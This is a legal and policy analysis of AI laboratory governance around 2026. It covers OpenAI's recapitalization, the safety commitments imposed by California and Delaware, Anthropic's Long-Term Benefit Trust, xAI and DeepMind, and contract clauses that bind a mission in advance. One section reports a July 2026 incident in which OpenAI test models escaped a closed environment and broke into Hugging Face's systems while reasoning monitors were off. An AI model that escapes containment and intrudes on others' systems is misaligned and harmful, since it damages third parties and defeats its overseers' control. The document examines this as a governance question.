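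Maryland's consultants estimated that a foundation with $1 billion would have about $40 million a year to spend. The foundation could have paid for useful clinics and dental care, but it could not have replaced an insurer that covered much of the state. It also would not have been selling affordable insurance, which was CareFirst's mission.

The difference matters more for an AI laboratory whose mission concerns how it builds and releases its technology. Suppose a nonprofit laboratory sells its business for a fair price of $10 billion and spends the money on safety research. The buyer then stops testing its models before release. The charity is still spending its money on its purpose, but it can no longer prevent the harm it was founded to prevent. Its research might persuade the buyer to be more careful, but the buyer can ignore it. The Queen of Angels court rejected a similar exchange when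 it refused to let a hospital charity switch to funding clinics.

The OpenAI Foundation has kept money and formal control, and the attorneys general attached safety conditions as well as financial ones. But Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the Musk trial that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part that "ensures safety." He was answering a question about research staff, so the remark may not describe the Foundation's whole role. If the directors see the Foundation as only a grantmaker, it could become a very rich charity with little influence over AI.

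The Foundation's wealth also gives it a reason not to use its control. If halting a model's release cut OpenAI's value by 10%, the Foundation would lose about $14 billion on the equity it held at the end of 2025. It could reduce this conflict of interest by selling ordinary shares and still keep its power over the directors, which comes from a separate class called Class N shares.

### Legislation

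The conversion statutes that protected these health charities do not cover AI laboratories. In 1995 California passed a health plan law modeled on the Blue Cross settlement. Maryland's law covers nonprofit hospitals, health insurers and health maintenance organizations, according to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Study of CareFirst and the Laws Affecting Nonprofit Health Service Plans* (2003). The Maryland law requires a finding that the deal is in the public interest. While the CareFirst case was pending, legislators added a ban on bonuses for executives who arrange a sale and required WellPoint to pay entirely in cash.

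Laws can also make conversion cheaper. Georgia passed one in 1995 that helped its Blue Cross plan argue that it owed the public nothing.

In early 2025 California Assemblymember Diane Papan introduced AB 501, a bill intended to block the kind of conversion OpenAI was planning. In April an amendment replaced its entire text with provisions about liens on aircraft. The AI proposal never became law, so the attorneys general had to rely on general charity law when they negotiated with OpenAI.

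According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI has more recently suggested that several AI companies each give the federal government a 5% stake, but has not said whether it would contribute new shares or existing ones. If all of OpenAI's stake came from the Foundation, the charity would lose about a fifth of its holding and the other shareholders would lose nothing. A charity can sell its shares at a fair price, but giving them to the government would be hard to reconcile with the conversion rule, even if the government spent the money well.

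## The safety conditions set by California and Delaware

The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have asked a court to stop OpenAI's recapitalization. Each agreed not to object in return for a list of commitments, many of them about safety and who controls the company.

OpenAI's commitments to California are in a 28-clause memorandum of understanding that its nonprofit signed with the California Department of Justice (2025) on October 27, 2025. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a Statement of No Objection at the same time. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) lists nearly the same commitments, but only California asked OpenAI to keep its headquarters in the state.

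### The Foundation's control of the company

The OpenAI Foundation controls the company through its Class N shares, which are separate from the ordinary shares that make up its 26% stake. While it holds them, its board alone appoints the company's directors and can also remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its public benefit, sell material assets, or alter its governance guidelines. It needs the same approval to issue more Class N shares, create most other stock with a vote on directors, or amend its certificate in a way that specifically harms the Class N holder.

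California's memorandum gives the Foundation the "sole" power to appoint directors but not the sole power to remove them. Not For Private Gain, citing OpenAI's corporate filings, explains that holders of two-thirds of the shares can also remove directors, up to a third of the board in any 12 months, although the Foundation would still choose the replacements. If each share carries one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against a removal, the other stockholders need about 90% of their own votes to succeed. If the Foundation had sold all its ordinary shares, they would need only 67%. Selling shares would reduce the Foundation's financial interest in a high share price, but it would also make it easier for investors to remove directors they considered too cautious.

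The nonprofit now has less control than it had before. It used to manage the business, and OpenAI had promised that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern." Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI. Both arrangements ended in 2025.

The company's mission must be identical to the Foundation's. Jennings described that mission as including the "safe development and distribution" of AGI, which gives safety more weight than the one-sentence mission in OpenAI's latest tax return. The company must also publish the OpenAI Charter, which includes a promise to stop competing with a safer project. The parties identified the Charter by its web address and did not require notice of changes, so OpenAI could argue that it may revise the page. An attorney general would answer that OpenAI promised the Charter as it stood in October 2025.

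### Decisions about safety and security

OpenAI agreed to an exception to the balancing rule for public benefit corporations. On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests.

Suppose a new model would earn the company $3 billion if released in March, but its testers want until June. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh the $3 billion against the risk. OpenAI's directors must ignore the money and ask which date is better for humanity. They could still choose March if they honestly believed that early access would do more good than three more months of testing, because the rule bars them from considering profit but doesn't require them to be cautious.

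The Foundation oversees safety mainly through its Safety and Security Committee. Altman was a member when the board set up the committee in May 2024, according to OpenAI (2024). The chair is now Zico Kolter, a computer science professor at Carnegie Mellon University. The chair is barred from sitting on the company's board but can attend all its meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get.

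The committee can require safety measures, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems," even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The company also agreed to sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security. It must supply, free of charge, the staff, research and models the Foundation reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

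Neither the company's certificate nor the memorandum defines "safety and security." The memorandum applies the mission-only rule to everything the committee does, but the committee's authority comes from a board resolution of September 15, 2024, which OpenAI has not published. The contract between the company and the Foundation is not public either. Outsiders therefore cannot tell exactly which decisions the company must bring to the committee. A model release clearly counts, but it is less clear whether the committee has a say when OpenAI lobbies against a safety bill, signs a contract with the Pentagon or moves computing power from safety research to products.

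### How binding the commitments are

California's memorandum works much like a contract. Disputes go to the San Francisco Superior Court, and ending the agreement takes the written consent of both parties, so a future OpenAI board cannot withdraw alone. A future attorney general could, however, agree to release OpenAI. If the company fails to publish a promised report, California can sue without having to prove that any director acted disloyally.

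The agreement contains no fine, no period for correcting a breach, and no automatic consequence. A judge could order the company to publish a report, but would find it much harder to draft an order requiring directors to stop thinking about money. California agreed not to object to the deal on the condition that the information OpenAI provided was accurate and complete. If it was not, the attorney general could still object, but a court would be reluctant to undo the deal after thousands of people had received shares.

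According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI risks penalties under SB 53, a California AI safety law, if it breaks its Frontier Governance Framework, which it published in May 2026 to comply with that law. OpenAI therefore risks more in fines by breaking a framework it wrote itself than by breaking its agreement with the state.

Under the memorandum, the Foundation's board may also decide to give up the Class N shares, which would end the Foundation's approval rights. The Foundation must give the attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before consenting to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a material reduction in the rights of the Class N shares, or a headquarters move out of California. Giving up the shares would presumably count as a change of control, though the parties did not define that term either.

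Notice gives the attorney general time to act but no veto. He can hire experts at the Foundation's expense, and the 21 days do not start until he has all the material facts. To stop the change, he would then have to persuade a court that the Foundation's directors were breaching their duties. If he failed, much of the rest of the agreement would be hard to enforce, because he made it with the Foundation and not with the company, and the Foundation would no longer control the business whose safety rules and public reports it had promised.

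In the memorandum, California promised only not to object to the recapitalization. The attorney general "expressly reserves all rights and waives none," so he could still bring claims over OpenAI's earlier conduct, such as the 2019 transfer of the nonprofit's intellectual property.

### The first year

In September 2026, Encode AI and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which had both criticized the restructuring, published a review of OpenAI's 20 substantive commitments as part of their Not For Private Gain campaign.

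| Rating | Number | Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | California headquarters; Class N control; identical mission; published Charter; committee's power to halt releases |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Directors' duties to the mission; charitable assets in California; Foundation's written approvals; committee's place and approval right; its chair's separate role; meetings with the attorneys general; 21 days' notice; annual training for directors on both boards |
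| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers and others |
| Uncertain | 1 | Conflict-of-interest policies and independent committees on the company's board |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Considering only the mission on safety; resources for the Foundation; majority of independent directors |
| To be determined | 2 | Second director who serves only the nonprofit; annual public report |

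The reviewers did not identify a definite breach, which is notable because they opposed the deal. But "presumed compliant" mostly means that nobody outside OpenAI has evidence of a violation. Only OpenAI and the attorneys general can check whether the committee's approval contract is in force or what OpenAI discloses at their meetings, although anyone can check where OpenAI has its headquarters or whether the Charter is online.

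The best evidence that the committee has real influence is Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial in May 2026. He said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models," and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He also said the company had not pushed back. His testimony counts against the claim that the Foundation's safety reviews never change a decision, but the delays are hard to evaluate because the public does not know why the committee asked for them or how long they lasted. The company may not have resisted because it respects the committee, or because the delays did it little harm.

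### The July 2026 security incident

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Staff had noticed suspicious activity weeks earlier and let the testing continue. OpenAI's tools for monitoring the models' reasoning were not running on those tests, and the company took about a week to realize its models were responsible.

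The incident tests the committee because the danger arose before any release, and the committee's best-known power is to halt releases. The important decisions were how to isolate the models, what to monitor and when to stop. The committee's authority to oversee safety practices in "model development and deployment" covers these decisions, but it can use that authority only if employees tell it what is happening. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The public also doesn't know whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warning signs. The committee may have had more influence afterward, since OpenAI said it would oversee the investigation, and the company slowed some training and promised to revise its safety framework.

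The incident does not by itself prove that OpenAI broke the mission-only rule. The rule bars directors from considering profit, but a company can be careless without considering profit. Employees, rather than directors, also made many of the decisions about the tests. An attorney general relying on the rule would need evidence, for example, that directors let risky testing continue in order to meet a release date.

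California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Department of Justice, 2026, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*). On November 16 he announced a lawsuit. He accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations and endangering state and private computer systems (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*), and of making AI agents "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect" users (Bonk, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*).

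Bonta could make those claims without relying on the memorandum because he had reserved his other rights. But the accusation of stonewalling is still relevant to the memorandum, in which OpenAI promised to give his office "timely information about its operations" before regular meetings. The lawsuit may also reveal more about the committee than the memorandum has, because a court can order OpenAI to hand over documents showing what the committee knew.

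### Paul Christiano and the missing annual report

On September 9, 2026, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano was joining its board and the Safety and Security Committee. Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He is a non-voting observer on the company's board, so his appointment met the commitment to have a second director who serves only the nonprofit, about seven weeks before the deadline.

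In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. He put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, but stressed that these were rough personal estimates. He said that joining the board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and asked people to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results."

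OpenAI agreed to publish "fully public reports at least annually" on its progress toward the mission. It had published none by September 2026, and none seems to have appeared by early December, more than 13 months after the recapitalization. The agreement sets no date for the first report, so OpenAI could argue that it still has time, but that is a strained reading of "at least annually." The agreement also lets OpenAI decide almost everything about the reports' contents. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to explain what counts as a safety and security decision, when the committee has delayed a model, and what staff the committee has. A report that covered only new products and charitable grants might satisfy the clause without answering any of those questions.

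### Whether overlapping boards make control nominal

The critics' main complaint is that the Foundation's directors are mostly supervising themselves. *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published in October 2026, counts 11 directors on the Foundation's board, all but Kolter and Christiano also directors of the company. It gives OpenAI credit for meeting the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, but not their intent. If removing a company director takes a majority of the 11, Kolter and Christiano need the votes of four of the other nine, who would be voting on their colleagues or themselves.

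The critics also point to directors' business interests. According to the report card, about two months after the memorandum OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chipmaker in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo hold shares. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, also runs Sierra, an OpenAI business partner. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers, according to Not For Private Gain. The memorandum requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent but lets the company's board decide who qualifies.

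The attorneys general defend the deal partly by comparing it with OpenAI's first plan, which would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Jennings said OpenAI had committed to a structure that "requires primacy for safety and security," and Bonta has said his office will watch whether OpenAI keeps to its mission. Critics agree that the deal was a substantial improvement on the first plan. The OpenAI Foundation says the attorneys general "helped strengthen the governance framework," and presents Christiano's appointment as evidence that it wants directors who will challenge prevailing assumptions. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties, although the company's own chief compliance officer helps provide it.

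The overlap should matter less for safety than for other decisions. On a safety question, directors must consider only the mission on both boards, so nine directors who followed that rule would have no reason to vote differently in the two meetings. They still face a conflict when deciding whether something is a safety question at all, because if it isn't, the company's directors may weigh profit. Lobbying, customer contracts and the choice of chief executive could all affect safety without anyone classifying them as safety questions. The legal duty also does not remove a director's interest in a business deal, or the awkwardness of overruling colleagues.

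Separate boards would not solve everything. The nonprofit's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, but the decision was reversed within days because staff threatened to leave. Still, directors with no role at the company would have fewer reasons to avoid such a fight. The critics' case would be weaker if the Foundation could show that its full board had ever overruled the company. The closest known examples are the two delays that Kolter described, which came from the committee.

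### What a share offering would change

OpenAI's planned public offering would not automatically end the Foundation's control, because the Class N powers do not depend on how much of the company the Foundation owns. Any amendment that materially reduced those powers would need the Foundation's approval and 21 days' notice to California. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the committee's contract will survive the offering.

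If new shares diluted the Foundation's 26% to 20%, the other stockholders would need about 83% of their votes to remove a director, instead of 90%. A public share price would also make the cost of caution more visible, since the price might fall the same day the committee halted a major release. The directors would have to ignore the fall when deciding about safety, but the investors who can vote to remove them would not have to.

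A listing would make it easier for stockholders to sue over how directors balance profit and mission. Stockholders of a private company need 2% of its shares to sue, worth about $17 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, whereas stockholders of a listed company need only $2 million worth. Some might sue because the company had neglected its mission, though others would probably complain that it had neglected their returns.

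OpenAI's share offering might also answer some of the open questions about safety. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy and Aguilar, 2026) describes a request by a coalition of more than 50 organizations to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share offerings. The coalition wants the SEC to pause the offering or attach conditions until OpenAI fully discloses the risks of its governance, including how they could affect investors financially. Investors have their own reason to ask what "safety and security" covers, since the answer determines when OpenAI's directors must disregard their interests.

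## Labs that hold no charitable assets

California and Delaware could bargain over OpenAI's safety rules because a nonprofit controlled the business. Anthropic, xAI and DeepMind also had public missions, but investors funded them. If a company like these drops its mission, the attorney general has no donations or other charitable property to protect. Only company law and the company's own charter bind its directors to the mission.

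### What changes when investors pay

Suppose two laboratories each raise $100 million and promise to test every model before release. One is a nonprofit funded by donors, and the other is a company funded by investors. Both later stop testing. The attorney general can sue if the nonprofit spends its money on anything but charity. The company's investors exchanged their money for shares, so the company owns the $100 million outright and there is no charitable trust.

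An investor can bargain for more, such as a contract that requires testing. But the investor can also waive that requirement, perhaps in exchange for a better price on the next round of shares, and the public has no say. Investors who relied on a false safety promise may be able to recover their losses under securities law, but that money goes to them, not to safety work.

The attorney general has the same powers over these labs as over any other business. Rob Bonta could probably have brought much of his November 2026 lawsuit over the Hugging Face incident against a company that had never been a charity.

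### Delaware's rules for public benefit corporations

The balancing rule for public benefit corporations (PBCs) mainly protects directors who want to follow the mission. If they delay a profitable model for safety reasons and a stockholder sues, they can answer that the law required them to weigh safety.

The law also protects directors who give the mission little weight. Under the Delaware Code, owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest when balancing the mission against other interests. Unless the charter provides otherwise, directors without a conflict who strike the wrong balance have not acted disloyally or in bad faith. Delaware companies can exempt directors from damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith, so a stockholder who won such a case might get a court order but no money.

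Since Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, its stockholders have been able to sue much more easily over how its directors balance profit against its public benefit. They now need to hold $2 million in stock, or about 22,500 shares at the next day's closing price of $88.91. Before the listing they needed 2% of the company's stock, worth roughly $30 billion at that price. No co-founder could have met that test alone, since each owned about 1.4%.

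A PBC must also report to its stockholders at least every two years on its objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, and how well it has done. It does not have to publish the report or let an outsider check it unless its charter or bylaws require it.

Dropping the mission has become easier for public benefit corporations. When Delaware created this type of company in 2013, it required a two-thirds vote to remove the public benefit from the charter. Legislators repealed that requirement in 2020. Now, as with other charter amendments, the board proposes the change and holders of a majority of the voting power must approve it, unless the charter requires more.

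### How Anthropic divides control

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on October 26 to go public, gives its public benefit as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic has five classes of shares.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the co-founders | 49.9% of the general vote, between them | Yes |
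| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

(Anthropic's Class N shares have nothing to do with the OpenAI Foundation's shares of the same name.)

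Anthropic's trust elects four of the company's seven directors and the general vote elects the other three, according to Zinner (2026) in *Anthropic After the IPO*. The founders' single Class F share decides those three elections however the public votes. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that new stock cannot dilute the share and that the founders would keep it even if they gave away nearly all their other stock. If most founders cannot agree on how to vote, the share follows the public's votes. It lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders still at the company.

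The trust has seats for five trustees, who may not directly hold Anthropic stock. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and choose their own successors. In October 2026 the four trustees were Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs.

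Anthropic's employees may get the final say over one of the trust's four board seats. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026) reports that when the trustees fill this seat, or remove its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and send the decision to an employee vote. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, is on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Without this seat, the trust and the founders would have three directors each, so in a serious disagreement the employees could end up choosing the director with the deciding vote.

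The trust also went months without a working majority. One of its directors resigned in May 2026, and the seat was still empty in late October. Under the charter in force before the share offering, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tied vote (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). The trustees had the right to appoint a fourth director but did not use it while Anthropic prepared for one of the largest share offerings in history.

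### Who can change the trust, and who can enforce it

In 2023, a supermajority of Anthropic's stockholders could change the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a blog post, quotes legal scholars who describe this as "a kind of failsafe against the actions of the Voting Trustees." If the required supermajority were 60%, a few large investors might be able to remove the trust's power, while at 90% almost nobody could. Longterm Wiki (2026), a machine-compiled site, lists approval by holders of 85% of the voting power as one way to make such changes under an earlier charter.

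The charter Anthropic adopted in September 2026 contained no such override. Converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes. loops inferred that any other way to dissolve the trust had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. On October 22 a Wall Street Journal article, republished by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), also reported that the trust's rules were undisclosed.

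The structure changed again for the public offering. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If that is right, the power to override the trustees has moved from investors to people inside the company. This would protect the mission better against investors who want faster returns, but less well against founders and employees who have convinced themselves that a mistaken decision is right.

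It is also unclear who would hold the trustees to their purpose. According to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, the 2023 terms gave the power to enforce the trust to the company and to groups of stockholders who had held enough of its equity for long enough. The company acts through its board, so directors chosen by the trustees would help decide whether to sue them. The stockholders most likely to qualify include Amazon and Google, which sell Anthropic computing power and profit when it grows. They might well sue trustees for being too cautious, but they have less reason to sue them for being too lax.

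Anthropic's trustees hold their one share to help the company balance the public benefit against its stockholders' interests. A trust that partly serves private investors normally isn't charitable, even if its trustees hold property for a stated purpose, so an attorney general would probably have no power to enforce this one.

Changing Anthropic's mission would be a separate step from changing the trust. Under Delaware's general rule, the board would have to propose the amendment, and the founders' 50.1% would then be enough to pass it. Under the old two-thirds rule, they would also have needed about a third of the other votes. Employees vote on some protections, which may be another obstacle. The main safeguard is that the trust chose four of the seven directors, and the founders could not put the change to a vote if all four refused.

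### xAI and DeepMind

Elon Musk set up xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, the state's version of a PBC. CNBC reported in August 2025, using state records, that xAI had given up this status by May 9, 2024. About three months after that date, Musk filed his federal lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its mission.

The two cases differ in law. xAI had taken investors' money, not donations, so its owners could change its purpose without taking anything from a charity. They did not need an attorney general's agreement, whereas OpenAI spent much of a year negotiating with two attorneys general. xAI's mission also did little to restrict later use of its assets. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, now owns xAI, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), and no public body had to approve a new purpose for xAI's models or data centers.

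Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that DeepMind's founders had spent years asking Google for more independence, including a legal structure like those nonprofits use. They thought no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they hoped to build. Google ended the talks that year, and in 2023 it merged DeepMind with another of its AI teams.

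After the sale, the founders had little to bargain with except the threat to leave, because they were asking Google to give up control of a company it had already bought. Before the sale, they could have refused to sell without the new structure, or written it into the contract and sued if Google broke the promise. A public benefit charter would not have helped much, because a sole owner can amend it.

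### Who can change the mission, object and keep the assets

| Laboratory | Who can change the mission | Who can object | Who keeps the assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Foundation's board, after notice to California | Attorneys general, dissenting Foundation directors, possibly donors | The Foundation's stake stays charitable, and investors keep theirs |
| Anthropic | The board, then a majority of the general vote | Trustees, by replacing directors; stockholders who own enough shares | The company, for its stockholders |
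| xAI | Its owners | Its owners | Its owners |
| Google DeepMind | Google | Google's stockholders, under ordinary company law | Google |

In the last three rows, a change of mission does not transfer any property. A group of Anthropic employees who thought the company had betrayed its purpose could resign, sell their shares and start a competitor, but they could not claim its models by arguing that they had stayed true to that purpose. Even the five objectors in the British example would have no case against these labs, because the money they claimed had come from donors.

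Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into its own Public Benefit Fund. At $88.91 each, they are worth about $75 billion, nearly half as much as the OpenAI Foundation's interest in OpenAI at the end of 2025. But Bilanz reports that the fund could support Anthropic's mission in other ways as well as giving to nonprofits. If so, Anthropic has not irrevocably dedicated the shares to charity, which California requires nonprofits to do with their assets.

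### Trustees instead of a court

Anthropic's founders did not think PBC status was enough. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company explains that it wanted directors to have the accountability and incentives to balance profit and mission when their decisions would have effects far beyond the company. There is a good case that trustees can hold directors to that balance better than judges can.

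Suppose Anthropic's directors ended outside testing to release a model two months earlier. A stockholder who sued would have to overcome Delaware's lenient standard for reviewing directors' decisions. The trustees could replace directors because they thought the decision was unwise, without proving that anyone broke the law, and could do so before the release. Musk's case against OpenAI, by comparison, took 21 months to reach a verdict. The trustees' power to replace directors also has no limitation period, and it may make directors more careful even if the trustees never use it.

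According to loops, the September charter required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The Wall Street Journal described the trust as able to block important decisions, but under that charter it seems to have exerted its influence through the directors it elected. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the filing gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy.

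It therefore matters which decisions reach the board. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, said he didn't think he had seen any explicit requirement that management defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). If executives can release one themselves, the trustees may learn of a bad decision only afterward. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, by contrast, can halt a release directly.

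The arrangement also depends heavily on who the trustees are. Frazier called it "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" and noted that the founders had helped choose the first ones. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. The October trustees were best known for work in health, economics, national security and physics, which partly supports his view. They could still hire experts or appoint directors who know the field. Someone who has run a central bank may also be better than an AI researcher at resisting pressure from a powerful company.

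A critic could also object that trustees who make mistakes are hard to correct. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's, it agreed to an independent board that would guard the ice cream maker's social mission. The board's decisions later led to a political dispute in which seven American states sold almost $1 billion of pension fund holdings, according to Fortune (2026). One critic, Fried, told the magazine that the guardians could do what they liked regardless of the harm to Unilever and "couldn't easily be removed." But guardians whom the owners could easily remove would not protect the mission when it became expensive. Anthropic's override is an attempted compromise, and its value depends on how many people must agree to use it.

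Trustees are most useful when the founders or directors want to protect the mission against pressure from investors. They are less useful if the founders, staff and trustees all come to believe that racing ahead is the responsible choice. An attorney general can sue a charity for changing its mission even when everyone inside it agrees with the change. At Anthropic, the outsiders who could sue over the mission would be stockholders, who would be asking a court to make their own company less profitable.

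## Clauses that decide the question in advance

Musk had no written agreement setting the terms of his gifts to OpenAI. This kind of uncertainty had already proved expensive for churches. McConnell and Goodrich cite more than $8 million in costs from the Episcopal Church's property litigation in Los Angeles and a California congregation that paid $8.89 million to leave its Presbyterian denomination.

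In *Jones v. Wolf*, the U.S. Supreme Court advised churches to settle ownership in documents before a dispute arises. They can create a trust, say where the property goes if a particular event happens, or name the body that will decide who owns it. An earlier Georgia case shows how much the wording matters. The deeds named only the local congregation, as in *Jones*, but the denomination won because the Methodists' rulebook listed circumstances that would create a trust for it, such as accepting the denomination's ministers.

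The justices warned that a court cannot interpret a clause that depends on a religious concept, so it must defer to the church. A court could interpret a clause about whether an AI model is "safe," but would find safety hard to judge. A laboratory's donors therefore do better to write clauses about facts, such as who tested a model and when.

### Trusts, restricted gifts and gifts that move

In an express trust clause, the laboratory declares in a signed document that it holds certain property as trustee for a stated purpose. The attorney general, a fellow trustee and, in some states, the donor can ask a court to enforce that purpose. The clause fails unless the property's owner signs it. It can also fail if the laboratory moves the property into a subsidiary that sells it to a buyer who doesn't know about the trust. A careful drafter would extend the trust to anything bought with trust money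 and require the laboratory to bind any company that receives the property to the same terms.

A restricted gift with named terms is narrower. In July 2000, the L.B. Research and Education Foundation gave $1 million for a professorship in heart and chest surgery at UCLA's medical school. The agreement appears in the California Court of Appeal's *L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation* (2005). The professor had to be a trained cardiac surgeon with tenure, an established research record and no administrative post in the department. UCLA had to send the donor a short report and accounts every year, forever.

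Terms this specific are easy to enforce but hard to meet. One of UCLA's lawyers worried about the level of detail, according to the Los Angeles Business Journal, but the university accepted the money because it thought it already had a suitable candidate. Several years later it still had not filled the post. Looser terms let the recipient decide what they mean. Above the Law, a legal news site, describes a university that told the holder of an endowed chair that at least half of the funding would go toward existing salary and benefits. That money may pay for something the university would have funded anyway.

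The L.B. Research agreement also provided that if UCLA broke the terms, the money would go to the University of California's medical school in San Francisco to support the same kind of professorship. If San Francisco closed its program, the money would go to another campus in the system. The university's president could choose a new purpose only if no campus had such a program, and had to take the donor's wishes into account.

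A conditional gift works differently from a trust. The recipient owns the money outright until it breaks the condition, and then loses it. A court can order a trustee to carry out the purpose, but the only remedy for breaking a pure condition is forfeiture. The California Courts of Appeal explained that judges therefore usually read unclear wording as a trust. Forfeiture is harsh, and most donors would rather have the work done than the gift forfeited. Judges will still enforce a forfeiture if the donor clearly asked for one. In the nineteenth century, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a deed that returned land to the seller if the buyer broke a condition.

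UCLA argued that the L.B. Research agreement had to be a trust because the money would stay within the University of California. The court disagreed because UCLA itself would still lose the money. The court was deciding only whether the donor could sue, so it had to accept the donor's reading of an ambiguous document. It noted that later evidence might change the result, and said the donor could have sued even if the agreement had created a trust.

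The agreement's weak point was that it named no one to decide whether UCLA had broken the terms. The donor said UCLA ignored its complaints and refused to transfer the money. The donor sued in October 2003, and by August 2005 it had won only the right to continue toward a trial.

Naming a successor also keeps the public from losing a gift entirely. U.S. Senator Augustus Bacon left land in Macon, Georgia, for a whites-only park. When the city could no longer segregate the park, Georgia's courts refused to redirect the gift and gave the land to Bacon's heirs. To avoid this, a laboratory's donors should name another charity, not themselves, to receive the money.

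### Vetoes and outside enforcers

A special share lets its holder block listed changes, such as a new mission or a sale of the company. The OpenAI Foundation's Class N shares do this, while the share held by Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust lets the trust choose directors instead. Vetoing a change is much quicker than suing, but a veto can't make a company act. If the charter promises outside testing, the holder can stop the board from deleting the promise but may have no power to make the company keep it.

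A veto is also useless if the holder stops paying attention. California lets a nonprofit require an outsider's approval for changes to its articles or bylaws, or give an outsider the power to choose directors. *Nonprofit and Consumer Cooperative Cleanup* (Runquist, 2008), written for a State Bar committee, reports that these arrangements often broke down. Institutions merged, closed or lost interest, and individuals died or became ill. Some nonprofits could not fill their boards because nobody answered their letters.

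The California Legislature's *AB 1233* (2009) lets an outsider's right to approve bylaw changes lapse in some cases. Under *Corporations Code section 5150* (Public.Law), the right ends if the outsider dies or ceases to exist. The nonprofit can also go ahead with a specific change if it notifies the outsider and gets no reply by a deadline, which may be as little as 30 days after the notice. Suppose a laboratory's bylaws give a university institute a veto over changes to its testing policy. If the institute's director is on leave and nobody opens the letter, the board can delete the policy. The bylaws can override this default, but the drafter has to know about it to do so.

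Naming an outside enforcer with the right to sue is useful because a court might otherwise decide that only the attorney general can sue. In *Musk v. Altman*, Judge Gonzalez Rogers quoted a comment in the Restatement (Third) of Trusts that a settlor who keeps an express power to control or advise the trustee has standing for that reason. A donor could keep such a power and name an institution to take it over if the donor dies. The enforcer still needs regular information about the laboratory and money for lawyers. It should not depend on the laboratory for grants, or it may be reluctant to sue.

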